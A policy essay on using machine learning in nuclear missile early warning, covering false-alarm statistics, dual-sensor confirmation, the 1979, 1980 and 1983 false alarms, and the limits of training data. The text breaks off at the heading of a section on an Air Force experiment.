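# Machine learning in nuclear early warning: scarce data, simulated training, faulty inputs and uncertain outputs

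## How missile warning works and where machine learning enters it

Early warning systems use satellites, radars and people who assess their data to detect and report a possible missile attack. The United States and Russia built theirs during the Cold War so that leaders could learn of a nuclear attack while the missiles were still in flight. In the United States, early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a network of perhaps 200 or more separate systems that also supports the president's decision and carries the order to the forces. Much of that network is decades old, and the Pentagon is replacing it. Officials, contractors and analysts have proposed machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples, for several of the jobs involved. Governments classify the working details, so public knowledge comes from official statements, company announcements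 and analysts who piece these together.

### From plume to president

A ballistic missile's motor burns for only the first few minutes of flight, but its exhaust is hot enough for infrared sensors in orbit to detect. The main American satellites that detect it form the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Hays explains in *On the Precipice* (2026) that SBIRS would probably give the first sign of a ballistic missile attack.

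A single bright spot is weak evidence of a missile, so software links successive detections into a track, which estimates one object's position and motion, and compares the track with preset limits. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, give a strong heat signature and a ballistic path as examples of what triggers an automatic alert. Very few tracks turn out to be missiles, and none has ever been a nuclear attack. Sodders (2023), in the Space Force press article *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. If both figures cover the same events, about five a month are real.

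Radar then provides a check on infrared detections, because reflected sunlight can trigger a false alarm in an infrared sensor but returns no radar echo. Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics is called dual phenomenology. Large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the polar routes, and others in Massachusetts and California detect missiles launched from submarines off the coasts. The radars also calculate launch and impact points and tell one type of vehicle from another. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes this work as semi-automatic, with trained staff as the final check.

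Radar coverage is uneven. The United States has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and Hays points to Chinese tests in 2021 of a partly orbital weapon that could approach from the south. Radar might detect a weapon on that path late or not at all. Ground radar also detects hypersonic glide vehicles later than it detects ballistic missiles, because glide vehicles fly lower.

Accounts differ on how strictly the two-sensor rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert goes out only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hruby and Miller write that a satellite detection alone triggers an alert at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), where analysts then look for the radar track. Hays thinks SBIRS data alone might be enough to wake the president. The most likely reading is that one sensor starts the process but nobody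 treats an attack as confirmed until a second has detected it.

NORAD's analysts check the detection, the radar evidence and the calculated target. Notification stops there unless they believe the alert, in which case they report to military and political leaders, who join a series of conferences over secure links. In an early conference, the leaders review the warning data. If the evidence strengthens, they hold a missile attack conference, and in a final one they oversee the sending of orders. In 1979, when a training tape produced a false attack warning at NORAD, the process halted before the missile attack conference. By that conference in a real attack, the president would be hearing advice from the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and choosing among strike options that a military aide carries in a briefcase.

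### Why the minutes are scarce

Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and for a regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic attack at only minutes. The whole sequence must fit within that time. Reliable public figures for the individual steps are lacking, so the following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a missile needs 25 minutes to arrive. Radar confirms it 10 minutes after launch, the analysts and the first conference take 5 minutes, and the order needs 4 minutes to reach the crews and take effect. That leaves the president 6 minutes to decide. If the flight lasts 20 minutes and the other steps stay the same, the president has 1 minute to decide.

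This subtraction matters because of launch under attack, the option to order retaliation after warning but before the incoming warheads land. (Hays calls this option "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for retaliation after the first detonations.) A government that wants to fire its silo-based missiles before the warheads reach them has a deadline, and it cannot take back a mistake, because nobody can disable an intercontinental missile after launch. It would have longer to find out what happened if it intended to absorb the strike and retaliate afterwards. Submarines at sea are much harder to destroy, so they do not impose the same deadline. Washington deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch before the warheads land or wait.

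### Written rules and learned rules

Automation in this field dates back to the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data. The first missile-warning radars filtered cluttered returns automatically, and by the 1970s satellite systems had software to pick missile plumes out of the background. Missile warning still relies on rule-based software to identify launches and trajectories, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025). Engineers write the rules themselves, for example that the software should raise an alert if an object is above a certain temperature and climbing faster than a certain speed.

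A machine-learning model also turns inputs into an output, but its behaviour depends on numerical settings, called parameters, that are set by training rather than chosen one by one by engineers. The training procedure runs the model on an example whose correct answer is already known, such as an old track labelled "missile" or "not a missile". It measures how far the output was from the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples.

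A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Most classifiers first produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and the people who deploy the model choose a threshold above which the system treats a track as a missile. If a real missile with a faint plume scores 0.4 and a patch of sunlit cloud scores 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 misses the missile and raises a false alarm over the cloud. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches the missile but keeps the false alarm, while raising it to 0.7 removes the false alarm but still misses the missile. No threshold gets both cases right, so fixing both requires a better model or better data. A score of 0.6 also doesn't necessarily mean a 60 per cent chance that the track is a missile.

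Mishra and Reiner write that nuclear planners have favoured systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. For learned models, transparency is a bigger obstacle than predictability in the narrow sense, because a trained model that nobody alters can also give the same output every time for the same input. An engineer can open a rule-based program and find the condition that raised the alert. Neural networks are behind most recent progress, but Hruby and Miller note that one can read out a network's parameters and still be unable to establish why they took those values.

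Rule-based programs and learned models can both fail badly on cases their makers did not foresee, either because no rule covers the case or because the training included nothing like it. Hruby and Miller cite three analysts, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, who expected nuclear systems to keep using rule-based software because the consequences of failure are so severe. The Space Force's work on false tracks, described below, already departs from that expectation.

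### Four jobs for a model

"Machine learning in early warning" can refer to four quite different jobs.

Detecting a launch means deciding whether a track is a rocket. The input is sensor data, the question has a definite answer, and the 6,500 events a month add to the archive a model can learn from.

Classifying the missile means identifying its type, or telling a warhead from a decoy. Hruby and Miller describe how software might compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Real examples exist because states test their missiles, but developers may have to add simulated ones for new or seldom tested types.

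Attack assessment is the judgement of whether a detected launch is an attack, who launched it, what it is aimed at and how large it is. A missile's trajectory gives its launch point and probable target. Intent is harder to establish, because the same missile leaves the same plume in a routine test as in an attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that a system may be good at detecting launches and still lack the political and military context that shows whether one is a threat.

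Strategic warning comes earlier than any of these, before any launch, and consists of intelligence that an adversary may be preparing to attack. (Saltini and colleagues use the term more broadly and include warning from sensors.) The inputs are satellite images of mobile launchers, intercepted messages, troop movements and diplomatic traffic. Mishra and Reiner list image recognition, language processing and predictive statistics as tools for analysing them. Even afterwards, it is often unclear whether a warning was correct. If a state disperses its missiles in a crisis and then does not fire, it may have been exercising, bluffing or preparing an attack that it called off.

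A model's good performance on one warning task is weak evidence that it will perform well on another. For example, a model that can distinguish missiles from sunlit clouds may still be unable to infer an adversary's intentions.

### The case for using it

The simplest argument for using machine learning in missile warning is the number of false tracks that people have to check. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told the defence technology news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. More satellites will add to the number. Software that removed 80 per cent of false tracks would cut them from 1,200 for each real event to 240.

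The other main attraction of machine learning is speed. Hruby and Miller reason that the faster analysts can compare infrared and radar signals, the more time leaders have to decide. Hays adds that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more people. But software can shorten only the time that people and computers take, not the wait for a missile to rise above the radar's horizon. In the example above, halving the 5 minutes of analysis would give the president 2.5 more minutes, but the 10 minutes before radar confirmation would not change. The gain also depends on leaders using the time to deliberate. Hays warns that speeding up the process through automation could bypass the sensors that corroborate a first indication, and he would put resilience ahead of speed.

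Agahi also argues for using models to monitor the sensors themselves. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and a model that has learned how a healthy sensor behaves could flag readings that suggest a malfunction. But a real attack would also produce readings unlike anything in the sensor's history, and a model that marked them as a malfunction would discredit a true warning.

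### What exists and what is planned

The best-documented project is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. It grew out of the winning entry in a 2022 competition for Space Force staff and had a budget of $5.4 million. The model uses dozens of a track's features, including motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. Sodders reports a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks in which the method cut false tracks by 80 per cent and discarded no real event. She does not say how many of the tracks were real. At the ratio of real to false tracks that operators see, a sample of that size would contain only 80 or 90 missiles, too few to give much confidence that the model will never discard one.

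Descriptions of the project also differ on what happens to a rejected track. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that reach operators. According to Stengel, the system will mark a track as doubtful and still show it to an operator, who decides. The difference is important for safety because an operator can overrule the system only if the track is still on the screen.

The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also gave 2025 as the start of operational use. There appears to be no public confirmation that this happened, so the project is best described as a prototype that came close to fielding. SBIRS reports missiles of every kind, not only nuclear ones, but the software is directly part of the nuclear warning chain.

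In September 2025, the U.S. Space Force accepted new processing software for missile-warning satellites for operational use, with more automation and a faster tempo, according to its *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*. That automation does not necessarily involve machine learning. Mishra and Reiner write that NORAD's Pathfinder tool combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. They present it as already aiding early warning, but the breadth of its sources suggests a general surveillance tool more than a nuclear one.

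The most ambitious project, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is still only a request for prototypes. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issued it with a deadline of 24 September 2026. The software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. New data must reach the operator's display within five seconds, and preferably within two. Outputs must come with confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from. Vendors must also document their models, their training and test data, and the procedures used to generate that data.

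DIU wants the alerts to support three arrangements: an analyst takes part in each decision, a human supervises from outside, or an automated workflow passes results straight to other machines.

DIU's description of the request does not mention nuclear warning, and Peck (2026) reported it in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* as a project for missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The request nevertheless covers all four jobs, from detecting events to attributing them to an actor and predicting behaviour. A successful prototype could go into production without a further competition.

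Dual phenomenology protects against error because its two sensors tend to fail separately. If one model combines their data into a single score, a fault in the model affects the evidence from both at once. Hays therefore wants fusion software to preserve the separate indications from independent sensors.

The public record on AI in nuclear forces consists mostly of stated intentions. In his 2025 statement to Congress, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a presidential decision on nuclear use. He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in nuclear systems, which implies that the gap remained. The Pentagon's position had shifted since 2018, when its nuclear policy review did not mention AI.

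Analysts disagree about how far the integration of AI has gone since. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI is already under way. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the national laboratories that look after American nuclear weapons. But research at a weapons laboratory is very different from putting a model in the warning chain, and they acknowledge that they are drawing an inference from separate pieces of evidence. Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although efforts such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity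 continued. Scharre and Depp's judgement fits the projects above better, because the documented work is on general missile warning and missile defence, although it could affect nuclear decisions through shared sensors.

### Russia and China

Less is known about the other two large nuclear powers, and the information is older. Hruby and Miller write that when the Russian system records a launch, it automatically sends a warning to the leadership. The operator on duty reports through a separate channel and can argue for blocking the warning as a suspected error. American analysts review an alert before it reaches the leaders, but the Russian warning and the operator's report are sent in parallel, so the output of a flawed classifier in the automated channel could reach the leadership before anyone had checked it. Petr Topychkanov, a Russian researcher whom they quote, says that autonomy has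 long been used in Soviet and Russian early warning but has never replaced the human in the loop.

In 2021, Hruby and Miller wrote that China relied entirely on ground-based sensors and so lacked the combination of infrared and radar. Russia had announced in 2019 that it was helping China build a warning system, which probably includes satellites. China does not disclose how a warning reaches its leaders. Studies that Hruby and Miller cite suggest that Chinese planners worry about missing an attack, which would favour a lower alarm threshold and hence more false alarms. Saltini and colleagues add that China can install new technology quickly because it has less Cold War hardware to work around. None of this shows that China or Russia uses learned models in its warning system. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but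 the agreement does not settle what software may do to the information those humans receive.

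## Why most alarms of a rare attack are false

Whoever receives a missile warning has to judge how likely it is that missiles are really on the way. That likelihood depends on both the quality of the sensors and software and the base rate, which is how probable an attack was in that period before the alarm sounded. The base rate for a nuclear attack is so low that even a very accurate system would give mostly false alarms.

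### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and threshold

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that set off an alarm. A system with a detection rate of 0.99 misses one attack in a hundred. The false-alarm rate is the share of attack-free periods in which an alarm sounds. The length of the period is a convention, but ten minutes suits a decision this short, and a year contains about 52,600 such periods.

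Both rates depend on the threshold chosen for the model's score. For example, a hypothetical classifier with a threshold of 0.5 catches 99 attacks in 100 and raises 10 false alarms per million quiet windows, or about one every two years. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might catch 999 attacks in 1,000 but raise 200 false alarms per million windows, or about ten a year. Raising it to 0.7 might cut the false alarms to 2 per million, or about one every ten years, but miss one attack in ten.

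Engineers faced this trade-off between missed launches and false alarms long before anyone proposed machine learning for early warning. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the satellites of the time compared infrared signals with stored signatures of Soviet missiles. Other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground gave similar signals. The senators called it "a continuing problem" to make the system sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming its operators.

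### From an alarm to the probability of an attack

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. To find the probability of an attack given an alarm, multiply the detection rate by the base rate, then divide by the total probability of an alarm from any cause. In symbols, with A for an attack in a given window and W for a warning in that window:

$$P(A \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(W \mid A)\,P(A) + P(W \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

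The vertical bar means "given", so P(W | A) is the detection rate, P(W | not A) is the false-alarm rate, and P(A) is the base rate.

The figures in the following example are illustrative, because governments keep the real error rates secret and nobody knows the real base rate. Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.001 a year, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ in any ten-minute window. The system has a detection rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ per window, which works out at about one false alarm every two years. Then:

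$$P(A \mid W) \approx \frac{0.99 \times 1.9 \times 10^{-8}}{0.99 \times 1.9 \times 10^{-8} + 10^{-5}} \approx 0.002$$

When this system gives an alarm, the probability of a real attack is about 0.2 per cent. At these rates, about 100 attacks would occur in 100,000 years, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 52,600 false alarms.

A system that stays silent in 99,999 out of 100,000 quiet windows can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm, because that figure measures how often it stays silent when there is no attack, not how often its alarms are right. Changing the threshold doesn't help much. For the invented classifier, the probability that an alarm signalled a real attack would be about 0.9 per cent with the high threshold and about 0.01 per cent with the low one.

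Still, 0.2 per cent is far too high to ignore. The alarm has raised the probability of an attack from about 1 in 53 million to about 1 in 530. Those odds justify precautions that do little harm and are easy to reverse, but they come nowhere near justifying a missile launch. The United States followed roughly this distinction during the Cold War. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Harold Brown, then US defense secretary, told President Carter that the bomber force had to go to a higher state of alert on any missile warning, however unlikely it might later turn out to be, because bombers on the ground needed time to escape.

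The base rate also varies from day to day. If a crisis makes an attack 100 times more likely, the probability that an alarm from the same equipment is real rises to about 16 per cent.

### What a second sensor adds

By the theorem, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which is 99,000 in the example. Before any alarm, the odds are 53 million to 1 against an attack. The first alarm changes them to about 530 to 1 against. Suppose a second sensor has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, so that a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely. If it also reports an attack, the odds rise by another factor of 99,000, to about 186 to 1 in favour. The probability of an attack is then about 99.5 per cent, even at the peacetime base rate.

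This is the statistical case for dual phenomenology, and it depends almost entirely on the sensors' errors being independent. If the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms, its agreement multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 10, and the probability of an attack is about 1.8 per cent. If it repeats only one in a thousand, the probability is still at most about 65 per cent. With fully independent errors, the two sensors would agree on a false alarm about once in 190,000 years. Nobody could confirm that figure by observation, so anyone who relies on it is relying on an argument that the sensors cannot fail together.

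The different physics of infrared and radar is a good argument of that kind, but it covers only the sensors, not the machine-learning model that processes their data. A model that combines infrared and radar data into a single score may have learned to give radar little weight if infrared was more reliable in its training examples. A strong reflection of sunlight could then push the score over the threshold even though the radar detected nothing, and the operator would see one confident alarm instead of a disagreement between two sensors.

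Two separate models can still make the same mistake. If one reads infrared and the other radar, but both learned from the same archive, in which a type of harmless rocket was wrongly labelled as a threat, both could misjudge the next rocket of that type. There appear to be no public measurements of how often models in a warning system would share errors, so the one in ten above is only an assumption. But the calculation shows that even a small proportion of shared errors would undo most of the benefit of the second sensor.

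Combining data can still help, because a fused model might recognise a faint missile from two signals that are each too weak to raise an alarm alone. The practice becomes dangerous when the fused score replaces the evidence that could contradict it, which is why Hays wants the separate indications kept.

Requiring two sensors to agree also makes a missed attack more likely. If each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and they miss independently, both will detect an attack only about 98 per cent of the time, so misses roughly double. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks article by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, then officials at the US National Defense University, describes the same effect in satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. When the ground software requires several of these sensors to agree before it issues a report, a report becomes less likely. Insiders call this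 "the silent sensor syndrome".

### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* gives a training exercise, a weather phenomenon and a malfunction as examples of events that a state might mistake for an attack. Each of these caused one of the three best-known alarms of the Cold War.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos that includes the defense secretary's report to Carter, traces the false alarm to a test attack scenario that had got into the live warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that software for testing NORAD's computers fed the display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted the exact failure could not be reproduced.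 The common story that someone loaded a training tape by mistake is therefore too simple.

The content of the display gave little reason for doubt. According to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, it had the signature of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The sensors showed that the alarm was false. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and infrared satellites were working and had detected none of them. Staff at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre noticed anomalies within 60 seconds, because they received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD.

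Brown told Carter that officers had judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. The two figures may refer to different moments in the same process. Meanwhile, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president.

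The 1980 fault was in the communications. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message to show that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June, a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

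When SAC telephoned NORAD, the staff there had no sign of any launch and no screen showing what their own system was sending out. Hart and Goldwater list three signs of the error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern expected of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. According to Brown, it took two to three minutes to recognize the error. Engineers then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced another false warning of attack, which led bomber crews to start their engines again.

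In both American cases the sensors reported correctly, and the error entered in equipment that all their data passed through or that produced the final message. Officers caught it because they could get some of the sensor data without going through that equipment. The satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles fed all four main command posts directly, while data from the other sensors went only to NORAD. A fusion model would occupy much the same position as NORAD's computers did. In the 1979 case the false input was a simulation designed to look like an attack, so a better classifier might only have been more confident that the attack was real.

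Soviet satellites gave the third alarm on 26 September 1983. They had only recently gone into service, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the system mistook sunlight and clouds for five American intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and little tested. He decided the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack. There seems to be no official record comparable to Brown's memos that shows how long his decision took.

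Petrov's reasoning fits Bayes' theorem quite well. A new system probably had a higher false-alarm rate than its designers claimed, and an alarm showing five missiles was much less likely in a real attack than one showing hundreds. But if the fault had displayed as many missiles as NORAD's screens did in 1979, the number would have counted in favour of an attack. An enemy might also begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. The contradiction between the display and the sensors in 1979 and 1980 was much firmer evidence of a false alarm, because nobody had to guess the other side's war plans to interpret it.

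### How many false warnings there have been

The best official figures cover the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980. When a detection needed discussion, American duty officers held a missile display conference. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences, prompted by natural phenomena, harmless launches or changes to the sensors. Officers called another 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980.

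A threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers, followed only if a possible threat remained. Hart and Goldwater list four of these conferences. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, lists five because it includes the repeat failure of 6 June. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

These figures make the example's one false alarm every two years seem too low. Threat assessment conferences occurred about three times a year. If the true chance of an attack was 0.001 a year, each conference had about a 1 in 2,700 chance of concerning a real attack when it began. The period was not typical, though, since its run of failures led the Senate to investigate. The false-alarm rate also depends on which alarms are counted. It was about 100 a year for possible threats, three a year for alarms that reached senior officers,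 and zero for alarms that reached the president through a missile attack conference.

An alarm can also be false when the sensor has made no mistake. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported to the White House that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By the late 1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*, the US Missile Warning Center was receiving data on up to 600 real launches a year. A perfect launch detector would have reported all of them, though none was an attack on North America.

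Accounts differ on how dangerous these false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the errors correctly. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators seem right about the launch decision, which was still several steps away. But they also asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data, and their conclusion doesn't answer that. There was some confusion at the command posts even after officers knew the data were wrong, so a false alarm can also contribute to missing a real attack.

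### If nobody knows the base rate

The calculation uses an invented figure for the chance of an attack, 0.001 a year, and history doesn't provide a better one. The United States has had missile-warning radars since about 1960, when echoes from the moon triggered a false warning of a missile attack at a radar in Greenland, and no nuclear attack has come in the roughly 66 years since. If the chance of an attack had been 1 in 10 every year, the probability of going that long without one would have been only about 0.1 per cent, so a constant rate that high is hard to believe. The probability would have been about 50 per cent at 1 in 100 a year, and about 94 per cent at 1 in 1,000. The record is therefore compatible with both of these rates and with anything lower.

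This table gives the probability that an alarm means an attack for a range of prior probabilities, using the example's error rates. The two-sensor figures assume that both sensors have sounded.

| Chance of attack per year | One sensor | Two sensors, independent errors | Two sensors, second repeats one in ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.002% | 65% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 95% | 0.2% |
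| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.8% | 99.95% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 16% | over 99.99% | 65% |

The exact percentages are unreliable, as those for one sensor vary by a factor of several thousand. But in every row, an alarm from one sensor is more likely false than true. This would change only if attacks became about as frequent as false alarms, which at these error rates would mean one every two years. Shared errors also greatly weaken the evidence from two sensors in every row. Agreement between two independent sensors makes an attack nearly certain, but less so if the base rate is very low.

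A yearly average is of limited use to leaders, who need the probability of an attack now and whose main evidence for it is political context. The National Security Archive's commentary describes an attack without a preceding confrontation as a remote possibility, though one that Washington planned for. An alarm on a quiet day therefore deserves much more suspicion than one during a war scare. If leaders in an extreme crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 per cent, an alarm from the example's single sensor would raise that to about 87 per cent. Most alarms are false in ordinary times, but this may not hold in a crisis, when leaders would be most inclined to act.

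A crisis may also raise the false-alarm rate, for instance because both sides hold more exercises and move more forces. If the rate rose tenfold, the 87 per cent probability that an alarm is real would fall to about 41 per cent. Leaders would have little basis for estimating either change at the time. False alarms are most dangerous during a crisis, because leaders then have good reason to take them seriously. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) model the danger as a chain of events in which false alarms arrive at random and war follows only if leaders misinterpret one.

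Nuño and Standley make the strongest case against relying on a low base rate. On the morning of Pearl Harbor, two American radar operators detected more than 50 approaching aircraft, checked their equipment and reported what they had seen. Headquarters told them that the aircraft were friendly bombers. Nuño and Standley argue that operators who don't believe in surprise attack will look for harmless explanations, and that an enemy could exploit this. They are right that the base rate isn't fixed, since an adversary who knows that operators doubt alarms on calm days has a reason to attack on one. But officers who treated every alarm as probably true would have been wrong each time in 1979 and 1980. A better remedy is to find evidence that distinguishes an attack from a false alarm within minutes, as checking the sensors directly did in those years.

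Weighing an alarm against its political setting is also hard to automate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green observe in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation often lacks the human flexibility to respond to events in their broader context. Developers could give a track classifier some of that context, for example as an estimate of tension from a strategic-warning model. Its score would then already reflect that context, and a leader who considered a high score more credible because of the crisis would be counting the same evidence twice.

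## Learning from too few real examples

There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so a model has no real examples of one to learn from. Data on other launches can also be inadequate. A missile type may have flown only once or twice, in which case more recordings of its flights would help. Sensors may also have recorded plenty of flights, but if most were single test shots, recording more of them would teach a model little about a salvo.

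### The launches on record

Launch detection has by far the most data. In *Satellite statistics*, on his site Jonathan's Space Pages, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell lists about 30,200 known suborbital launches, which include both missile tests and research rockets. The busiest year was 1970, long before any SBIRS satellite could record the plumes. He also counts about 7,400 attempts to reach orbit, including a record 329 in 2025. Orbital launches are useful training examples because a large space rocket's plume resembles a large missile's.

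Recent wars have added many more. *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (2026), a tally from open sources by FDD's Long War Journal, estimates that Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, 180 to 200 that October, and 550 to 570 in June 2025. It counts more than 1,400 fired at targets across the region between 28 February and 8 April 2026. McDowell's catalogue lists 268 suborbital launches of all kinds for 2026, so it evidently leaves out most wartime launches. American satellites gave warning of both 2024 attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*, so the archive presumably includes some of these salvos.

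In *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*, Grim (2025) reports that, according to a general, the US warning unit had tracked thousands of missile launches in two years. Sodders's 2023 figures imply only about 130 real events over a two-year period. Either the two counts cover different events or the wars raised the number. If the higher count is right, a launch detector has far more real missiles to learn from than the earlier ratio suggests.

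*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) argues that missile launches are so infrequent that training a warning model is unusually hard. This is right about new intercontinental missiles, though hard to defend for launches in general. *Hwasong-18*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes that North Korean missile's third flight test in December 2023, after which official North Korean reports suggested that it was already in service. CSIS's *Hwasong-19* lists a single flight of a larger missile, in October 2024. The next in the series, the Hwasong-20, was still untested when 38 North's *A New Rocket Motor Further Muddles North Korea’s Solid-Propellant ICBM Outlook* appeared in April 2026.

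These few flights also followed different paths from a missile in an attack. The third Hwasong-18 climbed to 6,000 kilometres and came down only 1,000 kilometres away, and the Hwasong-19 climbed to 7,000 kilometres over the same distance. A missile aimed at the United States would fly much farther and much lower.

Salvos of intercontinental missiles are rarer still. Erickson (2025) quotes a Pentagon report on an exercise in December 2024 in which China fired "several" of them in quick succession from a training centre. The same report estimates that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 silos. Data from a salvo of several missiles could help train a model to recognise a salvo of 100, but the difference in scale is large.

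Recent wars provide real examples for attack assessment, but these were conventional attacks at short and medium range. They are poor evidence on how to tell a Russian test from a Russian nuclear strike.

Models for strategic warning have only a handful of past nuclear crises to learn from, none of which ended in a nuclear attack. Falcone favours adopting machine learning and, in the master's thesis *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (2019), expects developers to fall back on wargames for training data. But players in these games may be too ready to use nuclear weapons. Falcone cites a study of 26 games in which players used them twice, whereas no US president has used them since 1945. A model trained on the games could therefore overestimate the danger.

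### How thin data mislead a model

A model overfits when it matches chance details of its training examples as well as the pattern they share. Suppose a missile's plume brightens by one unit every 20 seconds. A slightly noisy sensor reads 1.0 at 20 seconds, 2.3 at 40 and 2.9 at 60, where the true values are 1, 2 and 3. A straight line fitted to these readings misses each one slightly. A quadratic curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all three points exactly. At 100 seconds, when the true brightness is 5, the line predicts 4.9 but the quadratic predicts only 2.0, because it has fitted the sensor's noise.

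A neural network can have millions of adjustable parameters, so it can reproduce three Hwasong-18 flights perfectly and still be wrong about a fourth. The usual check is to train the model on some examples and test it on the rest, but with three flights, holding one back for testing leaves only two for training.

Class imbalance arises when one category greatly outnumbers another. With 1,200 false tracks for every real missile, a model that labelled every track false would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but miss every missile. Engineers can correct for this by counting each missed missile as 1,200 errors during training, but this adds no information about missiles. If the archive contains three flights of a given missile, the heavier weighting pushes the model to match those three more closely, which makes overfitting worse.

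In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. States test missiles from a small number of ranges, so a model given each track's location might treat "over a known test range" as the main sign of a missile and give a low score to a missile's plume over a forest road. Testing the model on launches held back from training would not expose the fault if they came from the same ranges, because the shortcut works for them too. Engineers could remove the location from the inputs, but the background terrain or the satellite's viewing angle might still reveal it.

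All of these problems become more dangerous under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. A model that depends on a shortcut may seem excellent but fail when missiles come from places not represented in its training data.

### The Air Force experiment

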